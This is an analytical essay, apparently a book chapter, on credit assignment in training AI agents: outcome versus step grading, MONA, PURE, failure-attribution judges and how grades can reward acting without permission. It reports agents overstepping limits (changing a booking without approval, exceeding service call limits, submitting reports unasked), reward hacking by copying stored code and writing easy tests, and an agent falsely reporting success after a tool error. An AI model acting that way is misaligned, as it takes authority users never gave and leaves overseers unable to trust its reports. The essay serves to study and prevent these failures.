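Step labels cost money and introduce their own mistakes, so they should provide something that outcome labels can't. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the statistical benefit of step labels can be smaller than people had assumed.

Their setting is learning from a fixed collection of runs. The usual worry is coverage, meaning whether the collection contains enough examples of the behaviour that training should produce. Suppose a good agent makes the right choice at each of 20 steps, while the agent that produced the data made it half the time. Only one run in about a million contains all 20 right choices. Learning from whole-run grades would seem hopeless. Yet the right choice at any *single* step may be common, which gives a step-level coverage coefficient of

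$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

Here d is how often state s and action a occur together, either under the good agent or in the data. If the state at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2 in this example.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that a bounded C is enough for outcome supervision too. Their method is related to the regression in the previous section. It fits rewards for the steps so that their sums match the recorded totals, then trains on the fitted rewards. It needs more runs than process supervision, but by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the run.

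Several assumptions limit what this means for agents:

- The total must be a sum of step rewards, and the family of functions that the method fits must contain the true ones. The leak that requires both an open link and a public post breaks the sum unless the state records the earlier call.
- A polynomial factor can still be large. For a run of 50 calls, a factor of the length squared is 2,500.
- The data must cover good behaviour. When the state is the whole conversation so far, states rarely repeat and C can be enormous. If the agent never asks for approval, C is infinite for asking, whichever kind of supervision the developer uses.

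The theorem compares two ways of observing the same reward, in pieces and as a total. If the step label measures whether the agent had authority to act and the final grade measures the client's satisfaction, they are different rewards. The theorem then gives no reason to think that one can replace the other, and more data doesn't change this.

A better outcome check can bring them closer together. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present ThinkingBox, a Microsoft sandbox in which agents handle refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for access. A second model plays the user. After each run, a program compares the database with the correct final version and, in 30 of the 507 test tasks, a judge model also checks the agent's closing message. The grade is a product of checks, each 0 or 1:

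$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

One missing, wrong or extra change to the records reduces the grade to 0. GRPO training uses this grade as the reward, without grading individual steps.

A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed 51.7% of the test runs before training on 187 separate tasks and 60.8% afterward. It improved most on IT support for a fictional bank, from 47.9% to 62.4%. Many of the tasks in that area involve access and approvals.

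*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a case directly about permission. A traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company rules require a manager to approve the change first. In 15 of 20 attempts before training, the model made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller the change was done. After 50 training steps, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20 attempts.

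The agent probably learned to leave bookings alone because this kind of overreach shows up in the final records. Without the manager's approval, the correct booking is an unchanged one, so the check doesn't need to inspect the steps. The agent could also have become reluctant to change anything, but the number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, which would be hard to achieve by doing less.

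### What a final state leaves out

Overreach that leaves a record is a fairly easy case for outcome supervision. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe another example, from a test of a model they trained on coding, terminal and office tasks. The user wanted the model to evaluate server vendors without placing orders or contacting them. A version from step 20 of training also submitted its report to the company's finance system, reasoning that a rule about archiving allowed this, and scored 0. A version from step 200 noted that nobody had asked for that submission, saved the report as a local file, and scored 1. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a change in behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the change occurred.

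Other overreach is no longer visible by the time of the check. An agent might open the data folder to everyone, let a program download the files, and close the folder again, leaving the final sharing settings correct. Or it might send the report first and ask for approval afterwards. If the user said yes, the records would be the same as if the agent had asked first.

Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the path of tool calls, so that agents could solve each task in any valid way. This is sensible for measuring completed work, but it also removes tasks in which an agent's only mistake is the path it took. Every remaining task has one correct final state, so a cautious agent fails if it stops to ask a human about something the task's designers considered settled.

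Good grades earned by the wrong method can become common during training. In an early run of Maco-RL, the agent had to write new software features, and the reward was 1 if the code passed its tests. Copies of the finished code remained in places such as old build folders, and outcome supervision rewarded code recovered from them as well as code the agent wrote itself. The agent recovered code this way in 12.3% of all runs on these tasks, and those runs made up 42.8% of the runs with a positive reward.

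The researchers removed the copies and protected the test files. That was probably better than having a judge look for copying at every step, because it prevented the copying. Developers can sometimes do the same with permissions, for instance by not giving the agent a tool that shares with everyone. They can't when the same tool is right for one task and excessive for the next.

### Rewarding foresight

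Step grades usually don't replace the final grade, so an early call can still earn credit for what happens later. This becomes a problem when the later reward is undeserved. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how useful each action looks for the future, and training uses only that approval and the action's immediate reward:

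$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \text{approval}(s_t, a_t)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards from all later steps. MONA leaves those rewards out, so an action gets no extra credit for happening to lead to a high grade. The agent can still make long plans if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

In one of the paper's experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests didn't depend on whether the program later passed them, so the model had no incentive to make them easy.

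Cursor's model had a similar incentive when it put off risky edits by asking questions. Under MONA, the questions would have earned credit only if the overseer thought they were useful, regardless of how they affected the later reward.

In the version of the report task where one client in ten can't open a folder shared with their address alone, accurate attribution favours the open link. If a MONA overseer prefers narrow sharing, the agent still learns to share narrowly, because the complaint arrives too late to affect the reward for the sharing call. The rate of good grades falls from 80% to 72%. That loss is worth accepting in this case, but the same mechanism can also keep the agent from learning something useful. If the overseer doesn't know about the sign-in problem, the agent won't learn from complaints that it should check the client's account before sharing.

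Training with MONA therefore misses strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. It also doesn't prevent a single bad action that looks good to the overseer. An overseer who thinks the "anyone with the link" setting is a harmless convenience will reinforce the agent's use of it more directly than any client would.

### When the agent learns to please the grader

When an agent is rewarded for each step, it can raise its total by adding harmless calls with positive scores, because the usual formula sums all future rewards. Suppose a reward model gives the open link 0.1 and the other four calls in the report task 0.9 each, for a total of 3.7. A careful run that needs only three calls, all scored 0.9, gets 2.7. The run with the overreach scores higher because it is longer, and a few more searches would raise its total further.

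Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this formula for many of the failures of process reward models in training. They found that models learned to produce steps of the kind the reward model liked, such as lengthy thinking, without solving the problem. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum:

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_T)$$

G_t, the return from step t onwards, is now the lowest score among those steps. The run with the open link gets 0.1 and the careful run gets 0.9, and extra searches can't raise either. Using the minimum also assigns blame more accurately within the run. The request for approval came after the link, and the lowest score from that request onwards is 0.9, so it isn't blamed for the link. The file search came before the link and is still blamed for it, although a good baseline would remove part of that blame.

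On mathematics, the minimum rule needed only about 30% as many training steps to match training on checked final answers, whereas the sum made training collapse almost immediately. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems produced the best model, which suggests that even the minimum rule benefits from checking some final results. The rule is also sensitive to the reward model's errors. If the model wrongly gives one request for approval a score of 0.1, that score determines the return for the request and every step before it.

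Another way to discourage filler is to score each step by its advantage instead of its value. Ten harmless calls that leave the chance of success at 0.8 would collect a total of 8 if the reward model scored them by value, but 0 if it scored them by advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal process reward, which supports this choice in theory.

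Grading each step can also teach an agent to take fewer steps. When Ma and colleagues applied GRPO's usual group comparison to their tool-call scores, the model learned to make fewer calls, since every call risked a below-average score. They fixed this by comparing each turn only with the same turn in other runs. An agent that learned to avoid calls might well drop the request for approval first, because the task can often continue without it.

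Wei and colleagues observed a milder form of the same mismatch when they split each run into separate training examples, one per turn. The agent often earned high turn rewards but still gave poor final answers. It answered 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 44.7% when trained on whole runs with the same kind of turn rewards. The turn rewards don't explain the whole drop, because splitting the runs also lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 33.5% when training used only a final reward.

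Judge models can also pass a run that reads well but is wrong. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and then ended the conversation with an ordinary closing message. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A grader who relied on these signs would have passed all of these runs, although 43% of the failures left at least one unwanted extra change.

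In one of their examples, an employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to edit, and was entitled to it. The agent tried to grant edit access, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had an account. The agent should have revoked the old access and then granted edit access, but instead it wrote that it had updated the employee's access. The message was polite, specific and consistent with company rules, so a judge who skimmed past the error could easily give the last step full marks. The database check showed that the employee didn't have edit access.

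### A lax grader and a strict rule

Training can quickly amplify a judge's leniency. In Maco-RL, the reward for office tasks combined automatic checks with a judge model's assessment, and it gave too little weight to invalid tool calls. At step 93 of training, one run of 144 turns received the full reward of 1.0 even though the parser had rejected 90 of the agent's tool calls. Two steps later, rejected calls appeared in all 256 office runs used for training and affected 94.3% of the agent's turns, and the reward then collapsed.

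Zhang and colleagues made the grader ask for evidence that calls had actually worked, and changed the training rules after each failure:

| Restarted from | New rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each malformed call, down to a minimum of 0 | Degraded again at step 146 |
| Step 130 | Allow half as much text and 50 turns instead of 150 | Collapsed again at step 187 |
| Step 170 | End the run with a reward of 0 at the first malformed call | Stable until step 270 |

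The weakness of the 0.1 penalty may come from the reward's minimum of zero. Ten malformed calls already bring the reward to zero, so another 80 don't lower it. When all the runs of a task end at zero, the agent also can't learn from the rewards to prefer the run with fewer errors.

Ending the run at the malformed call is a hybrid of step and outcome grading. The training method still gave every token in a run the same credit, but because the run stopped there, no later calls shared the blame and the agent couldn't go on to earn a good grade. The valid calls before the error still shared the blame, though a shorter run has fewer of them.

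The strict rule probably accounts for much of the recovery, since training stayed stable for 100 steps after the last restart, compared with 76 and 57 after the earlier ones. But the researchers tested the strict rule only with the earlier safeguards still in place, so the comparison wasn't controlled.

Applying the same rule to overreach would mean ending the run with a zero as soon as the agent exceeds its authority, but overreach is harder to detect than a malformed call. A simple program can recognise a malformed call with certainty at the moment it happens. The call that shares a folder with everyone is well formed, and it may be exactly what another user asked for. Unless the permission rules are precise enough for a program to check, a person or a judge model has to read the conversation to find the offending call, and judge models often pick the wrong one in a failed run.

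## Asking a judge to find the faulty step

Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a run to fail. A developer who knew which step was at fault could penalize only that step. Language models can identify it, but they often get it wrong, and an error that is a minor problem when debugging an agent can do real damage when training it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest gets the blame:

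$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

Here Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ^(t) is the run with step t corrected.

In the report task, the decisive mistake should be call 5, where the agent attaches last year's report, but that depends on what happens after a step is corrected. The paper leaves the earlier steps alone and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this puts the blame on call 2, the open link, because an agent that shares the folder properly and then does everything else correctly also attaches the right report. Later papers let the agent carry on from the corrected step, so the wrong attachment stays until somebody corrects call 5.

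### Who&When and its three prompts

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from a hand-designed team and have 5 to 130 steps each. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step at fault, which took 84 hours in total.

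The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, or it read step by step and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third version, a binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step was left. These are the results when the judge didn't know the correct answer to the question:

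| Prompt | Right step, generated teams | Right step, hand-built team | Right agent, generated | Right agent, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 13.5% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 12.0% |

On the short runs, all three prompts did worse than picking a step at random. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent but poor for naming the step. On the longest runs, step accuracy was close to zero with all three prompts.

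### How FALAT traces an error to its source

A mistake early in a run can make many later steps look wrong, so a judge needs to know which steps built on which. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, break the search into stages:

1. A language model describes how a sound run should go and what could go wrong. It sees the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between. A run can look perfectly consistent once every later step relies on the same early error.
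2. The program cuts the run into windows of equal length. The model summarizes each step and each window, and the program keeps the original text for later checks.
3. The model proposes candidates. A step qualifies if it contributed to the outcome, if it conflicts with the description from stage 1, or if the agent's reasoning, action and result don't fit together, as when it ignores an error message.
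4. The model labels the link between each pair of candidates. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may be a dead end that nothing later uses. The program drops candidates whose effects never reach the final answer and traces inherited errors back to where they began.
5. The model keeps up to three candidates. It checks whether each one introduced the error itself, and whether correcting it would lead to the right answer if the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones adapted. The earliest candidate that passes is the provisional culprit.
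6. The model compares this culprit with up to two steps on either side, argues for and against each, and switches if a neighbour looks more likely.

The test in stage 5 is only the model's opinion, because nobody corrects the step and runs the agent again.

FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on the generated teams and 29.1% on the hand-built one, each with a different language model. The summaries seem to matter most. Without them, accuracy with GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 42.0% to 31.7% on the generated teams and from 22.2% to 17.2% on the hand-built one.

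In the report task, FALAT would be justified in naming the attachment. It would also be justified in dropping the open link in stage 4, since nothing in the client's complaint depends on the link. That is correct if the developer wants to explain the complaint, but it means a better attribution method is more likely to leave the overreach unflagged.

### Better maps of the run

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a stronger method of the same kind. FALAT summarizes each window on its own, whereas in DeFA the judge reads one segment in full alongside summaries of all the others, so it can see where information came from and how later steps used it.

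In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing two rankings, and the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps, found that the table contained the film, and identified step 16 as the faulty step, as the experts had.

Using GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the labelled step in 52.7% of all 184 runs. FALAT's best single-model result, obtained with a different model, works out to about 40% on the same runs. AgentRx, which finds violated constraints in the log and passes the confirmed ones to a judge, scored between 35.9% and 39.7% in the tests by Deng and colleagues. A permission rule could serve as one of these constraints, but the judge would still be looking for the step that made the task fail.

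DeFA's links between steps account for much of its accuracy. Removing them from the final comparison while keeping the same shortlist lowered accuracy to 40.2%. The shortlist contained the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, but in about 30% of all runs the judge saw that step on the shortlist and chose another, even with the links. DeFA found the labelled step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 or more steps.

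### Reading a model's internal states

A judge's written answer may not reflect everything the model has picked up from the log. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore feeds the run to an open model and, instead of asking for an answer, records the numbers that some of the model's layers compute for each step. It also records how far these numbers are from those for the average step in successful runs. A small network, trained on runs with a labelled faulty step, then scores every step in the context of the whole run.

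Those labels are expensive. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, train without them, using runs that are known to have failed but in which nobody has marked the step. Their method, SOAP, finds patterns in the internal states that ordinary steps share and gives a high score S to steps that match them poorly. It then adds part of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they relied on:

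$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

B_i is the average score of the steps after step i, weighted by how much the model attended to step i while reading each of them, and γ sets how much B_i counts. The correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the generated teams, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the hand-built one. The method still needs some labels, because the researchers used a labeled fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

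Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labelled or failed runs at all. They compare how likely an action is under a model after reinforcement learning (π*) and under the version before it (π_ref):

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The constant β reflects how strongly training kept the two versions similar. For an ideally trained model, this ratio equals the advantage, and on Who&When it was nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically for attribution. However, the advantage is defined by the reward the model was trained on, so if that reward left out permissions, the score does too.

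Meanwhile, plain prompting has improved a great deal with newer models, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found:

| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT, best model for each | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP, with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
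| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. The rows don't all use the same test runs. The percentages for plain prompting are consistent with about 63 generated and 28 hand-built runs, so a single run changes the last column by 3.6 points. The best methods of late 2026 find the labelled step in about half of the short runs and about a third or more of the long ones.

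Zheng and colleagues also argue that small models' internal states contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. With the best prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified 14.3% of the faulty steps on the generated teams, while a simple classifier applied to its internal states identified 47.6%. But only the classifier was trained on labelled Who&When runs, so some of this gap probably comes from the labels.

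### Scores on planted errors

Accuracy is far higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark of about 12,000 failures. Its makers planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 of the text runs, and ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because attribution there is "nearly saturated".

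Some of this success may come from traces left when the errors were planted. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on each step in isolation, so it could not detect contradictions between steps. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another. However, the tests can't rule out that the mistakes were plain from the wording of the faulty steps, without any traces of planting.

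The log for the first agent also contained no reasoning after the planted error. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the same judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and every answer that became wrong named a step after the real error. Judges not fine-tuned on these runs lost at most 9 points.

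Natural failures are a harder test than planted errors. On another benchmark with both kinds, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A developer who trains a judge on planted errors should check it on natural failures before using it to assign penalties.

### What 46% accuracy means for training

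Suppose a developer trains the agent by penalizing only the step that FALAT picks. At 46% accuracy, 54 of the penalties from 100 failed runs would fall on a step other than the labelled one. At the 29.1% accuracy FALAT achieved on the hand-built team, about 71 would.

That is still more precise than uniform credit, which puts only about 11% of the blame for a failure on the faulty step, because the generated runs average about nine steps.

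But under uniform credit, a request for approval that loses credit in a bad run gains credit in a good one, and in the report task the two average out to zero. The judge reads only failed runs, so when it wrongly blames a step, no reward from a good run offsets the penalty.

If the 54 misplaced penalties in the report task fell evenly on the other four calls, each would get 13.5. The open link would happen to deserve its share, but the request for approval would be penalized wrongly.

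Whether the agent then asks for permission less often depends on how often the judge blames what the agent does instead. Suppose runs fail equally often with and without a request, but the judge blames the request in 13.5% of the failures that contain one and blames whatever the agent did instead in only 5% of the others. Training would then make requests rarer, and collecting more runs would only make the decline steadier. ProVer tests the judge's choice by restarting the run, which catches some of these mistakes before they affect training.

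### Near misses

For debugging, a judge that is a step or two off is often good enough, because the developer reads the steps around the one it picks. With DeepSeek V3.2, FALAT found the exact step in 29.1% of the hand-built team's runs and came within five steps in 49.1%. Totaling a judge's answers over many runs can also be useful, as all three of the original Who&When prompts correctly identified which agent in the hand-built team was most often at fault.

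Deng and colleagues also showed that diagnoses can help an agent directly, by using DeFA's analyses of failed spreadsheet tasks to revise the agent's written instructions. On new tasks, the agent was 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate than when the same procedure used its own analyses. Written advice can describe a mistake correctly even if the step number is slightly off.

A penalty goes to the step that the judge names. An agent usually asks for approval immediately before the action that needs it, so if it attaches the wrong file and the judge names the step just before, the penalty goes to the request for approval. Errors of one step can be very common. Given the whole transcript at once, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of Who&When runs and was off by exactly one in another 28.8%.

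Spreading the penalty over the neighbouring steps doesn't solve the problem. A window of five steps on either side contains up to eleven steps, so with FALAT's 49.1%, the faulty step would receive only about 4.5% of the total penalty if every window were full.

### Do judges blame late or conspicuous steps?

A judge does more harm if it keeps wrongly blaming the same kind of step. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of a bias toward later steps. It had the same judge look for the faulty step with and without the later part of the run. When the judge saw the later part, it blamed a later step in 59 of 70 runs and the same step in ten. The average shift was about half the length of the run. The judge also favored steps that opened or revealed a file relevant to the correct solution, choosing one in 90% of runs against a baseline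 of 41%.

A judge can also be biased toward early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge on failed airline tasks, where the labelled step usually came near the end. In 18 of the 32 longer runs, the judge picked one of the first two steps. When the agent's mistake was failing to do something, the benchmark labelled the point where it gave up. The prompt hadn't mentioned this, which explained part of the disagreement. After a change to the prompt, the judge's average choice moved from 28% of the way through the run to 73%. Its accuracy roughly doubled but was still lower than that of always naming the last step.

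The same ambiguity would arise if an agent sent an email without the approval it needed. The missing request isn't a step in the log, so a judge could reasonably blame either the email or the earlier moment when the agent should have asked.

A simple correction for position is unlikely to be enough. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced SOAP's attention weights with a general preference for earlier steps, accuracy on the generated teams was at best 40.7%, only slightly above the 39.2% without correction. None of these studies measured how often judges wrongly blame requests for approval, so a developer would need to check this on their own agent's runs.

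### Failures without a single culprit

The definition of a decisive mistake works badly when two calls share responsibility. In the leak that needed both an open link and a public post, choosing the earliest decisive mistake puts all the blame on the link. When either call alone would have caused the failure, neither is decisive. FALAT's formal definition allows for a set of steps, but Who&When has only one label per run. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be imprecise when errors interact. ReCast is trained to score the labelled step above all the others, although Jin and colleagues note that the others may contain errors too.

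People also disagree about the labels. The three Who&When experts were each unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and settled them by discussion. A judge that names a different but defensible step counts as wrong, so some of the 54 "misplaced" penalties may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that accepts several attributions for one failure. Annotators may also find it easier to agree on whether each step was right than on which single step caused the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a set of 8,509 steps that annotators marked as correct, neutral or incorrect, with 89.1% agreement.

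Failure attribution begins with a failed run, which is the larger gap for permissions. If the agent attaches the right report and the client is happy, nobody asks the judge to find a faulty step, and the open link goes unnoticed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, so a check of the final result won't send those runs to the judge. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) goes beyond failed tasks, with separate tests for unsafe actions and for refusals on safety grounds.

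The opposite problem arises when the user refuses a proper request and the agent stops. A judge that considers only the result could blame the request. DeFA's judge has to consider whether a *correct* alternative was available, which helps if it treats sending an unauthorised email as incorrect. If no authorised action could have made the run succeed, the judge should find that no step was at fault. ReCast and SOAP can't produce that verdict, because they always select the step with the highest score. If the developer penalised the agent for the steps they select, it would be penalised every time a user refused a request.

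## When the overall grade misjudges permission decisions

More accurate attribution can't correct a grade that ignores the harm that acting without authority can cause. In the earlier example of the client who couldn't open a narrowly shared folder, the agent learned the wrong lesson, but this did little harm. Such a lesson is much more harmful when an unauthorised action nearly always works but occasionally does serious damage.

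### Asking or acting

Suppose an agent often does a task that calls for the user's approval. If it acts without asking, it completes every task, but in 2% of runs it causes harm equal to the value of 20 completed tasks. If it asks first, it causes no harm, but the user sometimes refuses, so it completes only 95% of tasks. If a completed task is worth 1, acting without asking is worth an average of 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.60 per run, and asking first is worth 0.95.

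| | Acting without asking | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Grade for completion alone | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grade for completion, with 0 for every harmful run | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If the agent asks in half of its runs, the true advantage of asking is +0.175. Under the completion grade it is −0.025, so training makes the agent ask less.

The bottom row shows the results if somebody notices every harm and fails the run. Acting still scores higher, because 0 is the lowest grade and an unfinished task already gets it, so a leaked customer database counts the same as a report that never went out. Asking gets a 0 in 5% of runs and acting in only 2%, so acting looks more reliable.

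The grade is right about some kinds of mistakes. With these figures, acting without asking is better if the harm is worth less than 2.5 tasks, which may be true of losing a file that the user can easily restore. It would also be better if the time and annoyance of each question outweighed 0.35 of a task.

A scale from 0 to 1 could in principle rank the two choices correctly. If a harmful run scored 0, an unfinished task 0.95 and a completed one 1, acting would average 0.98 and asking 0.9975. But the grader would have to score unfinished work only 0.05 below finished work, and a thumbs-up or five-star rating is too coarse for that.

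Another solution is to let the grade go far below zero. A grade of −19 for each harmful run reproduces the true values, but standard GRPO can cancel the effect when it divides by the standard deviation. If seven runs in a group of eight get 1 and the other is harmful, the harmful run's advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether the harmful run is graded −19 or 0. Dr. GRPO skips the division and preserves the difference. With either method, if the agent never asks, about 85% of groups of eight contain no harmful run to learn from.

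### Harms that users don't notice

Users are unlikely to notice every harm, and they may miss the worst ones most often. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used them to define 23 ways an agent can depart from what its user expected. A language model found 6,623 instances of these failures in the posts. In 7.5% of them the agent did work outside the task, in 4.2% it took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked an unnecessary question.

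These shares describe what people post about, mostly in forums for programmers. They barely correlated with how many people in a follow-up study had experienced each failure.

In that study, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness, while asking unnecessary questions scored 1.93. Acting without asking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice.

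Some of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Still, users notice an unnecessary question much more easily than the absence of a necessary one, so they will probably penalise unnecessary questions more consistently when they grade conversations.

### Overreach in a run that succeeds

When the client in the report task is happy, the agent also gets credit for the open link. An agent trained on such grades could learn that taking extra access is part of doing the job well.

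Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, showed this kind of learning with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and GRPO. In one task, the agent completed computing jobs partly by calling an external service, and its instructions limited the number of calls. It could finish the required work within the limit, but extra calls got more real work done and so earned more reward. Shen also trained a version that lost 1 point of reward in any run that broke the rules.

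| | Before training | Rewarded for work alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (out of 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when extra calls were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Each figure comes from 48 attempts. The reward measured work accurately, and the agent became more capable. But in 70.8% of its runs where the limit applied, the agent rewarded for work alone broke the limit and earned more than any run within the rules could have. Because the violations raised the reward, no improvement in attribution would have discouraged them.

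Most real training tasks probably don't reward overreach so directly, and Shen tested what happens when only some do. When a quarter of the training runs rewarded breaking the limit, the agent committed these profitable violations in 18.8% of test runs, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on only such tasks. But the mixture only delayed the problem, and by 128 updates the agent trained on it committed profitable violations in 97.9% of test runs.

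Shen designed the tasks to reward breaking a rule, so these figures don't show how often ordinary office work rewards it. Shen also leaves open whether larger models would change as much.

This kind of learning shows up in the logs of successful runs. A developer could track the share of well-graded runs in which the agent changed access or used a powerful tool without the user's authorisation. If that share and the average grade both rise from one version of the model to the next, training may be rewarding overreach.

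Running the same task with and without permission is a clearer test. In one such pair, Shen's penalised agent made 9 external requests under the limit and 17 when the instructions allowed more, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

Users' ratings can also fail to reflect their objections to what the agent did. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, yet their average success rating was 3.70 out of 5.

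That was the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so the objection may have lowered the score somewhat. Sending the email also wasn't clearly overreach, since the task included it and at least one student had told the agent to do it. But when the agent saved an unrequested schedule file in another task, eight of the 20 were surprised, and that task's average success rating was 4.30.

### A request blamed for the delay

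A user in a meeting may take hours to answer a permission request. Suppose a report gets a good grade 80% of the time if it goes out in the morning and 60% of the time in the afternoon. If one request in four delays the report until the afternoon, asking lowers the chance of a good grade by 5 percentage points on average. It is correct to attribute this drop to the request, because the agent would not have had to wait without it.

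The agent would learn to ask less often. It might also learn to ask earlier or to put several questions into one message, and both would be improvements. These predictions about what agents would learn from delays are inferences from how training works.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents access more private data than a request needs. Its completion score is the share of the necessary tool calls that the agent made, so an agent that asks a clarifying question and makes no call gets 0 for that request. Seven models averaged 0.74 when told to ask for clarification and 0.95 when given an exact list of the tools they could use. The paper acknowledges that clarification might do better if somebody answered the questions. If a developer used this score as a reward, the agent would lose credit each time it asked a question instead of making a call.

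Timestamps would help a developer recognise this problem. If runs where the user answers permission requests quickly get the same grades as runs without requests, and only runs with long waits do worse, the grade is penalising the agent for the user's response time. The developer should compare similar requests, because a confusing request may take longer to answer. The agent does deserve blame for some requests, such as asking again about something the user has already approved.

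### A request blamed for the user's refusal

A refused request can contribute to a failure without being a mistake, as in the example of the user who said no. The ask-or-act example shows how much can be lost when a completion grade penalises refusals.

Suppose the agent asks in 100 runs and the user refuses five times. Two of the refusals prevent the harmful runs, and three stop tasks that would have gone well. Each prevented harm saves the value of 19 tasks, because the agent would have completed one task and caused harm worth 20. Each unnecessary refusal loses one task. The net gain is 2 × 19 − 3 = 35 tasks, and all of it comes from the five refused runs. Under the completion grade, those five runs score 0, while the other 95, where asking made no difference, get full marks.

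An agent trained on these grades could learn to ask about harmless actions and carry out risky ones without asking. It could also learn to write requests that users are likely to approve, such as "May I share the folder with the client?" before opening the folder to anyone with the link. Shen's experiments didn't test either of these inferences.

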